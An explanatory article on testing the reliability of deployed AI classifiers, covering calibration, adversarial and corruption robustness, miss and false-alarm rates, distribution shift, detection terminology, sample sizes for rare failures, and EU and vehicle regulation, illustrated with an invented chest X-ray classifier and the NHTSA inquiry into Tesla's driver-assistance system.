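# Reliability requirements for deployed AI systems: calibration, detection quality, changed conditions and multiple sensors

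## What accuracy and attack tests leave unmeasured

In engineering, reliability means that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated period, with evidence that it does so. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) borrowed the term for machine-learning models in *PLEX* because researchers mostly measured them by accuracy on test data that resembled the training data. The distinction between reliability and accuracy matters most where errors can injure people, as when software reads medical scans or steers a car. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures a system's capability, while a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (the places, users, equipment, weather, inputs and period that the claim covers), and documented evidence.

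Developers often measure a system's accuracy under deliberate attack as well as its ordinary accuracy. Both measures are useful, but a system can do well on both and still be unfit for use.

### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of what follows uses an invented example, a classifier that reads chest X-rays and has two classes, "collapsed lung" and "clear". The model takes in the X-ray as a grid of pixel values and computes one raw score for each class. A function called softmax rescales the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so raw scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier outputs the class with the highest number.

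That highest number usually also serves as the system's confidence, its estimate from 0 to 1 of the chance that an output is right. The arithmetic does not guarantee that outputs with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88% of the time. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and it must be tested separately.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the highest-scoring class is correct. The usual benchmark for image models is ImageNet-1k, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compares 326 image models and lists a top-1 accuracy of 76% for ResNet50, an older network that is still popular, and 88% for the model ranked best overall. Top-1 accuracy gives every error the same weight, whether the system misses a collapsed lung or wrongly flags a clear scan, and whether its confidence was 0.51 or 0.99.

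### The worst small change

Adversarial accuracy is the same count after someone has altered each input, within a set limit, to cause an error. For images, the limit usually caps how much any one pixel may change. A common cap is 4/255, or four brightness steps on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

The standard way to look for such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts from a random point within the limit and computes which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction and, if the result exceeds the limit, replaces it with the nearest permitted image (the "projection"). After many repetitions of these steps, the test counts how often the classifier still gives the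 right answer.

PGD is a search, so it can miss a change worse than the one it finds. Mądry and colleagues checked how likely that was by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final errors clustered tightly, without outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack using the same gradient information would do much better. Eight years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

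The limit makes the test precise but also narrow. Fog washes out the whole picture and hides distant objects, changing most pixels by far more than four brightness steps. A new hospital brings other scanners and patients, and a worn sensor mounting may blur every frame for months. These changes are milder than an attack in one respect, because nobody chose them to defeat the model, but they lie far outside the set that PGD searches. A model that withstands every permitted change can still fail in ordinary fog, and coping with fog doesn't protect it from a crafted change that no one can see.

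Across 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found that resistance to attack had no statistically significant correlation with resistance to image corruption, accuracy on pictures from other domains (such as sketches), or calibration. They also compared two versions of 19 network designs, one with standard training and one with a longer recipe called A1. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 79% and 80%. With A1, the share of that accuracy that survived attack rose from 0.12 to 0.47, but the share that survived corruptions such as JPEG compression and altered contrast fell from 0.50 to 0.06. A buyer who saw only the accuracy and attack figures would have picked the A1 models. Hesse and colleagues caution that each of their measures is a proxy and that another protocol might give a different result.

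However, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, can also help against changes unrelated to attack. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tried it on five sets of small medical images and then corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar distortions. On four of the five sets, the adversarially trained models performed better on the corrupted images. On retinal scans, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) rose from 27.72% to 60.90% under corruption but fell from 82.90% to 72.60% on clean images. The corruptions were artificial, and the study did not test data from an independent source, such as another hospital. A theoretical analysis, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), finds that adversarial training can help or harm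 performance under changed conditions, depending on how separable the useful features are and how strongly the training data tie the right answer to an irrelevant cue. Attack results may therefore carry some information about performance in fog or at a new hospital, but the size and even the direction of the effect cannot be known without testing those conditions directly.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

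Accuracy also hides which errors a system makes. Suppose the X-ray classifier reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a collapsed lung (all counts invented):

| | Collapsed lung present | Lung clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a collapsed lung | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| System reports nothing | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real targets that the system failed to report (10 of 50, or 20%). The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly reported (19 of 950, or 2%). Precision is the share of its reports that were real targets (40 of 59, or 68%). Accuracy is 97.1%, but a system that never reported anything would score 95%.

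These rates depend on the operating threshold, the score above which a deployed system acts, reports an object or raises an alarm. With two classes, choosing the higher score amounts to a threshold of 0.5. If the hospital lowers it to 0.3, the same model might miss only 4 collapsed lungs but raise 76 false alarms. The miss rate drops to 8%, the false alarm rate climbs to 8%, and precision falls to 38%. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each case caught, and a figure for the model alone doesn't reflect that decision.

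### Three ways for the data to change

Every rate so far describes one set of test cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. Write x for the input and y for the true outcome. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of the three usual kinds:

- **Changed inputs (covariate shift).** The distribution of x changes, while the chance of each outcome given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. A night-time street looks unlike a daytime one, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
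- **Changed frequency of outcomes (prior probability shift, or label shift).** The distribution of y changes, while the inputs that go with each outcome, p(x | y), look as they did before.
- **Changed relation between input and outcome (concept shift).** The distribution of x stays the same and p(y | x) changes, for instance because doctors revise the definition of a disease and the same scan now deserves another label.

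Inputs change for many ordinary reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, more fog than the designers expected, a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, and a software module designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit. The correct answers have not changed in any of these cases. The model fails because it learned little about the kinds of input it now receives.

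A change in how common a condition is can do harm even when the model's error rates stay the same. If the invented X-ray system moves to a clinic where 5 scans in 1,000 show a collapsed lung instead of 50, and its threshold, miss rate and false alarm rate don't change, it will report about 4 real cases and 20 false ones per 1,000 scans. Its precision will fall from 68% to about 17%. Staff who see five false alerts for each real one may well stop checking the alerts.

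Pure concept shift does not change the inputs, so monitoring them cannot reveal it, and someone has to check outcomes.

Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that the assumptions of pure covariate shift and pure label shift have been criticised as insufficient for common tasks, and it studies shifts that combine the two. A new hospital may well differ in all three ways at once, with its own scanner, sicker patients and different diagnostic habits. Inputs can also come from a class that was missing from the training data. Authors use different names for this case; Hodge and colleagues, for example, use the arrival of a new class to illustrate label shift.

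### Two systems with the same scores

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, read the same 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung. Both face the same PGD attack within the same limit.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| The 40 errors on unaltered scans | Clear lungs reported as collapsed | Collapsed lungs reported as clear |
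| Confidence on those errors | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.97 or higher |
| Miss rate | 0% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 4.2% | 0% |
| Precision | 56% | 100% |

B would look better than A if judged only on precision and the false alarm rate, but B's errors leave patients with a collapsed lung waiting, while A's errors lead a radiologist to look at a healthy person's scan sooner than necessary.

Suppose the hospital has a radiologist read every scan for which the system's confidence is below 0.8, and each system also gives such low confidence to 60 of its correct outputs. With A, the radiologist reads 100 scans, including all 40 errors, and the 900 unchecked outputs are all correct. With B, the radiologist reads only 60 scans, all of which the system got right, because B's confidence is high on its 40 errors. The review costs money without catching any errors, and 40 of the 940 unchecked outputs are wrong.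 That is an error rate of 4.3%, slightly worse than the 4% without any review.

### Three meanings of "detection"

One might conclude that the hospital should buy a system with good "detection", but the literature uses that word for three different abilities.

The oldest sense of "detection" is finding objects or events, such as a tumour in a scan or a stopped car in the lane. An object detector reports which objects are present and where, and it fails by missing objects or raising false alarms.

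Detection can also mean that a system detects its own errors, giving low confidence to outputs that are likely to be wrong so that a person or a fallback can take over. System A does this well, and System B does not do it at all. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines the rule as letting an output through if its confidence score is at or above a threshold and filtering it out otherwise.

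The remaining sense is noticing unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or is of a kind that the training data did not represent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) separates this task from error prediction but uses the same simple score for both, the highest softmax value. Sharing a score may have helped to blur the distinction between the two tasks.

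An error detector and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can easily disagree. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed that was missing from the training data, an error detector should accept the answer, but an OOD detector may well flag it. If it mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, the error detector should flag the answer and the OOD detector should not. Jaeger and colleagues object that most work on OOD detection claims to be aimed at catching errors but scores methods only on whether they recognise unfamiliar data. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods optimised for OOD detection are generally worse at detecting failures.

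Low confidence doesn't reliably mean that an input is unfamiliar, either. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes a model that was trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. It was highly uncertain about some of the digits but showed little uncertainty about some of the clothes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors actually measure whether a prediction is unconfident or the model's internal features are atypical, and that some of the resulting errors are irreducible. Tran and colleagues note that "out-of-distribution detection" used to mean spotting classes absent from training, while "out-of-distribution" now covers any type of shift.

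A US investigation involves all of these abilities. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect the conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Not detecting the vehicle is a miss, while not detecting the glare is a failure to notice unsuitable input, and the late warning left drivers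 relying on output that was already wrong.

According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA estimates that its upgraded inquiry covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and in July it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency requested measurements that no accuracy score includes, with or without an attack: the maximum distance at which the system detects things in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between the first detection of poor visibility and the alert to the driver.

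### The questions a reliability test must answer

- What counts as a failure, how bad is each kind, and under which operating conditions and for how long does the claim hold?
- Of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, are about 80% right?
- Do wrong outputs get lower confidence than right ones, and does the system flag inputs unlike those it learned from?
- At the operating threshold that people will actually use, how many real targets does it miss, and how many false alarms does it raise?
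- How far does each of these figures move in fog, at a new site, or with a worn sensor?
- Where several sensors back each other up, can a single event disable them together?
- Who checks, after release, that the answers are still true?

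## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The requirement "the system shall reliably detect collapsed lungs" can't be tested because it doesn't say what counts as a failure. It lacks a failure definition, operating conditions and evidence, which Pan and colleagues draw as the three sides of a "reliability triangle". A testable requirement must specify all three and include a number before testing begins.

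### Failure, conditions and evidence

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. Pan and colleagues also count a right answer as a failure if the system reached it in an unacceptable way, such as by taking an unauthorised action or breaching privacy. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it can't support a conclusion and refers the case to a person. That is sensible, but a system that referred every case would never fail, so a requirement that gives credit for referrals also needs to cap them.

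The definition should also include severity. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. Suppose one system makes ten errors per 1,000 cases, each with a severity of 1, and another makes one error per 10,000 cases, with a severity of 100. The formula gives both a risk of 0.01 per case, but few hospitals would consider them interchangeable. An average is misleading when most failures are benign and some are catastrophic, which Pan and colleagues warn is the case for AI agents. It is safer to set a separate rate for each class of severity.

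For the X-ray classifier, a complete requirement might look like this (every detail is invented):

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Move scans that show a collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue |
| Serious failure | The patient has a collapse wider than 2 cm and the system raises no alert within five minutes |
| Minor failure | The system raises an alert for a clear lung |
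| Operating conditions | Adults, frontal scans, the scanner models now in use at three named hospitals, one software version, twelve months |
| Permitted rates | Fewer than 1 serious failure per 1,000 patients with such a collapse; fewer than 100 minor failures per 1,000 clear scans |
| Evidence | No serious failure among 3,000 different patients with such a collapse; two radiologists who have not seen the system's output decide which patients those are |
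| Grounds for a new test | A new scanner model, a new software version, a change in who gets scanned |

The last row is there because, according to Pan and colleagues, evidence supports a claim only for the exact configuration that was tested, and only while the operating conditions stay materially the same.

### Why a count is not a rate

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58. But Pan and colleagues calculated that Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's 0.083. At those rates, Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox fewer than 100,000.

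Even the rates do not show whose cars were safer. A disengagement is not a crash, some companies may have driven on harder roads than others, and the measure excludes dangerous behaviour whenever the human driver did not take over.

The nine crashes in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system also lack a proper denominator for calculating a failure rate. The agency's figure of about 3.2 million vehicles is the size of the fleet, but a car that is never driven in fog cannot fail in it. A rate for this defect would require the number of miles people drove in poor visibility with the system switched on.

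The unit also affects how strict a given number is. Suppose an automated shuttle must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its path. If it meets 50 of them an hour, a shuttle at that limit misses one about every 20 hours. On a closed industrial site where it meets one a week, it misses one about every 19 years.

### From costs to a threshold

Once someone has priced the two kinds of error, the operating threshold follows by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a target is present, and suppose for now that the system states it correctly. If the system acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

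p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a missed collapsed lung and a needless urgent review are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the hospital judges the miss to be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. With each miss counted as 99 false alarms, the invented classifier also does better at a lower threshold. At its original threshold of 0.5, it had 10 misses and 19 false alarms, for a weighted total of 1,009. At 0.3, it had 4 misses and 76 false alarms, for a total of 472.

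With a threshold of 1%, small errors in low probabilities can greatly increase the total cost. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.8% to each of 1,000 scans, but 2% of them show a collapsed lung. Because 0.8% is below the threshold, the system raises no alerts and misses 20 patients, at a cost of 1,980. Alerting on all 1,000 would have cost 980, so an error of 1.2 percentage points roughly doubled the cost. If the system had assigned 60% to a group in which the true share was 90%, the error would have been 25 times larger but added no cost, because both numbers are far above 1% and the system would have alerted either way.

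Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, illustrate this with a game. A player receives $20 and may keep it, or pay it back to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. An AI system outputs its confidence that the box holds the $100. Canal and colleagues calculate that the player should open the box when that confidence exceeds 25%, and conclude that calibration matters only in a narrow range around that value.

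The conclusion is right for a single fixed decision, but the threshold should be 20%. Opening an empty box loses $20 and leaving a full one gives up $80, so the formula gives 20/(20 + 80). Canal and colleagues credit the player with $80 for a full box, but she would end up with $100. At a stated confidence of 22%, she should open the box under the 20% threshold but not under theirs, so an error in the costs can be as harmful as an error in the confidence.

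The narrow range also moves when the costs change. A second hospital that sets the cost ratio at 9 to 1 will use a threshold of 10%, so a system sold to both hospitals needs trustworthy probabilities around both thresholds.

The simple formula assumes that an alert averts the whole harm. If it averts only half, the harm averted falls from 99 units to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2%. The formula also assumes that the fiftieth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful if staff stop responding. The ratio of 99 to 1 is a judgement about patients and staff time that cannot be derived from measurements of the model, so the requirement should record who made it.

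### How many cases show that failures are rare

Suppose the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of seeing no misses in n encounters is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system sitting exactly at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

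0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate. (The 95% describes the test procedure and has nothing to do with the confidence that the system attaches to its outputs.)

If the test is to tolerate one miss, the chances of zero misses and of exactly one must together stay below 5%:

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, which requires about 4,740 encounters.

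A test that allows two misses needs about 6,300 encounters. The tester has to choose among these plans before testing starts. Someone who plans for 3,000 encounters, sees one miss and then continues to 4,740 gives the system a second chance to pass, and a system exactly at the limit would pass this combined procedure about 7.6% of the time. Testing several limits at once creates a related problem, which is a matter for the release decision.

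A short test can also fail good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only 74%. A maker whose system is good but not superb should therefore run a longer test that tolerates some misses.

All these numbers are counts of encounters with a real target. Finding 3,000 collapsed lungs takes 60,000 scans at the invented hospital, where 50 scans in 1,000 show one, and 600,000 at the clinic, where 5 in 1,000 do. A hospital could instead pull known cases from its archive, but these would include only the collapses that radiologists recognised, and the system may well overlook the same ones they did.

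### Three thousand frames of one pedestrian

Many video frames of one pedestrian are very weak evidence that a detector will find the next pedestrian. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 3,000 frames of her in 100 seconds. Her coat, the street and the light are the same throughout, so a detector that finds her in the first frame will probably find her in the rest. If it finds her in all 3,000, the formula above gives a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 only if each frame is wrongly counted as a separate encounter.

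Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of observations in each group and r is the correlation between observations in the same group. For 300 scenes with 10 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. A test without misses then supports a miss rate below roughly 1 in 180.

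Nobody is likely to know r well for failures that have hardly ever occurred, so it is better to write a requirement that does not depend on it. The requirement can count each encounter once, as a miss if the system had not reported the pedestrian while the vehicle could still stop. Some dependence will remain, because separate encounters can happen on the same route or in the same fog. In medicine, two scans of the same patient raise the same difficulty.

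In the California data, allowing for dependence between disengagements changed the conclusion about Waymo. Pan and colleagues compared the scatter in monthly disengagement counts with the scatter that independent events would produce. The observed scatter was about twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI, another company in the data. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but after Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter, that trend was indistinguishable from no change. They advise the company to keep monitoring "rather than to report progress". Pony AI's decline of about 14% a month was still distinguishable from no change after the correction. The correction widens the margin of error but does not explain the clustering, which might come from changes in the fleet or the routes.

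### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act places its heaviest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law (Annex I) and AI for certain sensitive uses (Annex III). The provision closest to reliability, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The maker must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans.

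Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no figures. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but leaves the maker to set the level of performance. It is more specific about attacks and names poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake, but it does not mention calibration or miss rates. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define the article's main terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

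These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its stated reasons include delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation does not change the wording of Article 15, but it lets the Commission limit the article's application where product law already protects people equally well. Systems that meet certain conditions under the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products will also count as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements.

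Harmonised standards, which are those the EU has cited in its Official Journal, were supposed to supply the missing detail. If a maker follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the matching duties. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The page for *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date of the part on accuracy, two days after the high-risk duties were originally meant to apply. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part as "not specific to any particular sector", so it seems unlikely to set a miss rate for chest X-rays or any other specific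 use.

The invented hospital's classifier would normally count as a medical device, so the delayed 2028 date applies to it. A model already on the market by then is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital that buys in 2027 and wants a testable miss rate will therefore have to write it into the contract.

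### What the vehicle rules ask for

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because vehicle approval law is in the section of Annex I that the Act exempts from most of its requirements. The requirements for cars therefore come from other sources.

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe how to arrive at a target and support it, but leave the permissible miss rate to the vehicle's maker. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian. Under this standard, the maker sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and plans enough testing to show that the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and the argument that they are safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which is less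 settled than a full standard.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules took a similar course with its first regulation for fully driverless cars. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the regulation was adopted on 24 June 2026 and is built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. Makers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, prove that their simulators are credible and keep monitoring performance after release (UN News, 2026). According to an account on GlobalAutoRegs of a March 2026 session, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on these elements "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

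The forum's draft did require the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Turning that standard into a rate requires data on human drivers, and the choice of data can decide the result. Commenting on draft rules for automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for acceptance criteria based on recent accidents in the same area and type of service. It warned against judging automated valet parking by decades-old national averages that mix different kinds of vehicle.

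### Who should set the number

If the law sets a numerical threshold, every maker must meet the same standard, nobody can lower it after seeing the results, and an inspector has firm grounds for refusing a product that misses it. The word "appropriate" gives an inspector much weaker grounds, especially when the company seeking approval has also chosen the metric and the operating conditions.

One argument for letting the maker set the figure is that the same limit doesn't suit every setting. The limit of 1 in 1,000 that let the shuttle miss a pedestrian every 20 hours would be lenient on a city street and strict on the industrial site. The worst failures are also too rare to count before release. If careful human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles (a round number for illustration), showing at 95% confidence that a driverless car does better would take about 300 million miles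 without a fatal crash. If the law required a pass mark, regulators would tend to choose events frequent enough to count, such as disengagements, which a company can reduce by telling its drivers to intervene less. A safety case can instead combine simulation, track tests and engineering analysis, but it depends heavily on the competence of its reviewers.

The argument for flexibility is a strong reason to leave the value of the limit open, but a much weaker reason to leave the form open. A law could let the maker choose the rate and still require a definition of failure, the unit of exposure, the number of independent cases and the confidence level. Article 15's duty to declare accuracy requires much less. The maker of the hypothetical X-ray classifier could truthfully declare 97.1% accuracy in the instructions for use, even though the classifier missed one collapsed lung in five.

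## Measuring whether confidence can be believed

The formula for the operating threshold assumes that the system outputs the correct probability of a target. A tester can't check this for a single patient, whose lung either has collapsed or has not, but can check calibration over many patients. Calibration is enough for the formula to work. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that someone who sees only a calibrated system's outputs can do no better than to treat them as the true probabilities, however harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

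### What calibration requires

Write f(x) for the probability that the system outputs for input x, and let y be 1 if the target is present and 0 if it is not. The system is perfectly calibrated if

E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs.

The left side is the average of y, and so the share of real targets, among the inputs with output v.

Many tests check only the confidence in whichever class the system chose. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives a 90% probability of a collapsed lung to 100 scans, of which 80 show one, and a 10% probability to another 100, of which none do (all numbers invented). Its confidence in the chosen class is always 90%, and it is right on 180 of the 200 scans, which is also 90%. It therefore passes the test, even though both probabilities of a collapsed lung are 10 percentage points too high. A hospital that sets its threshold on the probability of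 a collapsed lung has to test that probability.

In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) reports that the most common form of calibration is "confidence calibration", which checks the probability given to the chosen class. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probability to be right separately, and full calibration requires all the probabilities to be right at once. Lane notes that full calibration can matter for safety when an unlikely outcome would have severe consequences.

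### Computing the error and drawing the diagram

Exact outputs such as 0.9137 seldom repeat, so testers usually group outputs with similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |accuracy − mean confidence|.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 outputs:

| Mean confidence | Outputs | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
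|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0300 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.55 | 150 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | | **0.0425** |

An ECE of 0.0425 means that confidence was off by about four percentage points on average. Even so, the 600 outputs with a confidence of 0.95 contained 60 errors, twice the 30 a user would expect. The ECE also does not show that every gap in this test is overconfidence, since a system that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same score.

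A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of outputs. A perfectly calibrated system would follow the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane advises placing each point at the group's mean confidence instead of the middle of its range. If most outputs between 0.9 and 1.0 have a confidence of 0.99 and their accuracy is 0.95, a point drawn at the middle of the range, 0.95, would sit on the diagonal and hide the overconfidence.

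The diagram also needs error bars. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n outputs is √(a(1 − a)/n), which gives 0.012, 0.029 and 0.041 for the three groups. The gap at 0.95 is four standard errors wide, so it is almost certainly real. The gap at 0.75 is just as large but only 1.7 standard errors wide, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Whether a given ECE is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a low ECE is weak reassurance when one kind is much worse than the other. Gopalan and Hu show that if the best and worst outcomes of a decision differ by one unit, a person who takes the outputs at face value loses on average at most twice the true calibration error, compared with the best use of the same outputs. The invented hospital counts a miss as 99 false alarms, so the limit there is 198 times the calibration error. In the earlier example, where scans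 with an output of 0.8% really had a 2% chance of a collapsed lung, the calibration error was 0.012, so the limit was about 2.4 false alarms per scan. The actual loss was 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the hospital would need a calibration error of about 0.0005, which no test set of ordinary size could establish.

### How the figure misleads

The ECE depends on how the tester forms the groups. Suppose 500 outputs have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 88% of the time, and another 500 have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 82% of the time. If one group covers everything from 0.8 to 0.9, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, and the ECE is 0. Splitting this group at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.06. The formula averages within each group before it takes the absolute value, so overconfidence and underconfidence in the same group cancel. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) point out in *A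 Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that the grouped error can be zero even if the model is miscalibrated.

Narrower groups reduce the cancellation but increase the noise. Random deviations in different groups can't cancel, because ECE uses the absolute value of each group's gap. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 standard errors in each group. A perfectly calibrated system with ten groups of 100 outputs, all with a confidence near 0.8, would therefore have an ECE of about 0.03. With 1,000 outputs per group, it would be about 0.01. In the worked example, a perfect system would score about 0.015 on average, so the measured 0.0425 mostly reflects real miscalibration. For a system with a true calibration error of 0.01, most of the score could be noise.

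The ECE can also jump when the outputs hardly change, even with unlimited data. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one that never has the target and one that always does. A system that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, since the target is present half the time. If the outputs change to 0.499 for the case without the target and 0.501 for the case with it, each value has its own observed frequency, 0 or 1, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. Grouping the outputs doesn't solve the problem, because an odd number of equal-width groups puts both outputs in the middle group, where the errors cancel, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates them.

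Gopalan and Hu take this as a sign of a defective measure, because a negligible adjustment would make the system perfectly calibrated again. The ECE is partly defensible here, though, because the new outputs separate the two cases completely, and a user who knew that could make perfect decisions. Someone who takes 0.501 at face value misses that opportunity but is hardly worse off than before. The ECE measures this missed opportunity rather than any new harm.

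### What a finite test can establish

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the calibration error. In statistical terms, no estimator is uniformly consistent. Chatterjee and Barber give a precise bound for the squared error. If a system's outputs cover some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size there is a distribution of data for which the estimate is off, on average, by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 when c is 0.5.

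To see why, consider two cases in which a system's outputs spread continuously around 0.5. In the first, a target is present half the time whatever the output, so the system is calibrated. In the second, each exact output value always leads to the same outcome, but neighbouring values follow no pattern. For example, 0.50012 always means a target is present, while 0.50013 always means there is none. A tester who sees each value at most once cannot tell the two cases apart, yet the squared calibration error is about 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An estimate halfway between is still off by about 0.125 in both.

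Real systems are unlikely to behave so erratically, and calibration error can be estimated if the gap between output and frequency changes reasonably smoothly. Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting the outputs, multiplying each residual (y minus the output) by its neighbour's, and averaging the products. The average is zero in a calibrated system and positive in a miscalibrated one, because neighbouring outputs tend to err in the same direction. For any fixed system, this estimate approaches the true squared calibration error as the sample grows.

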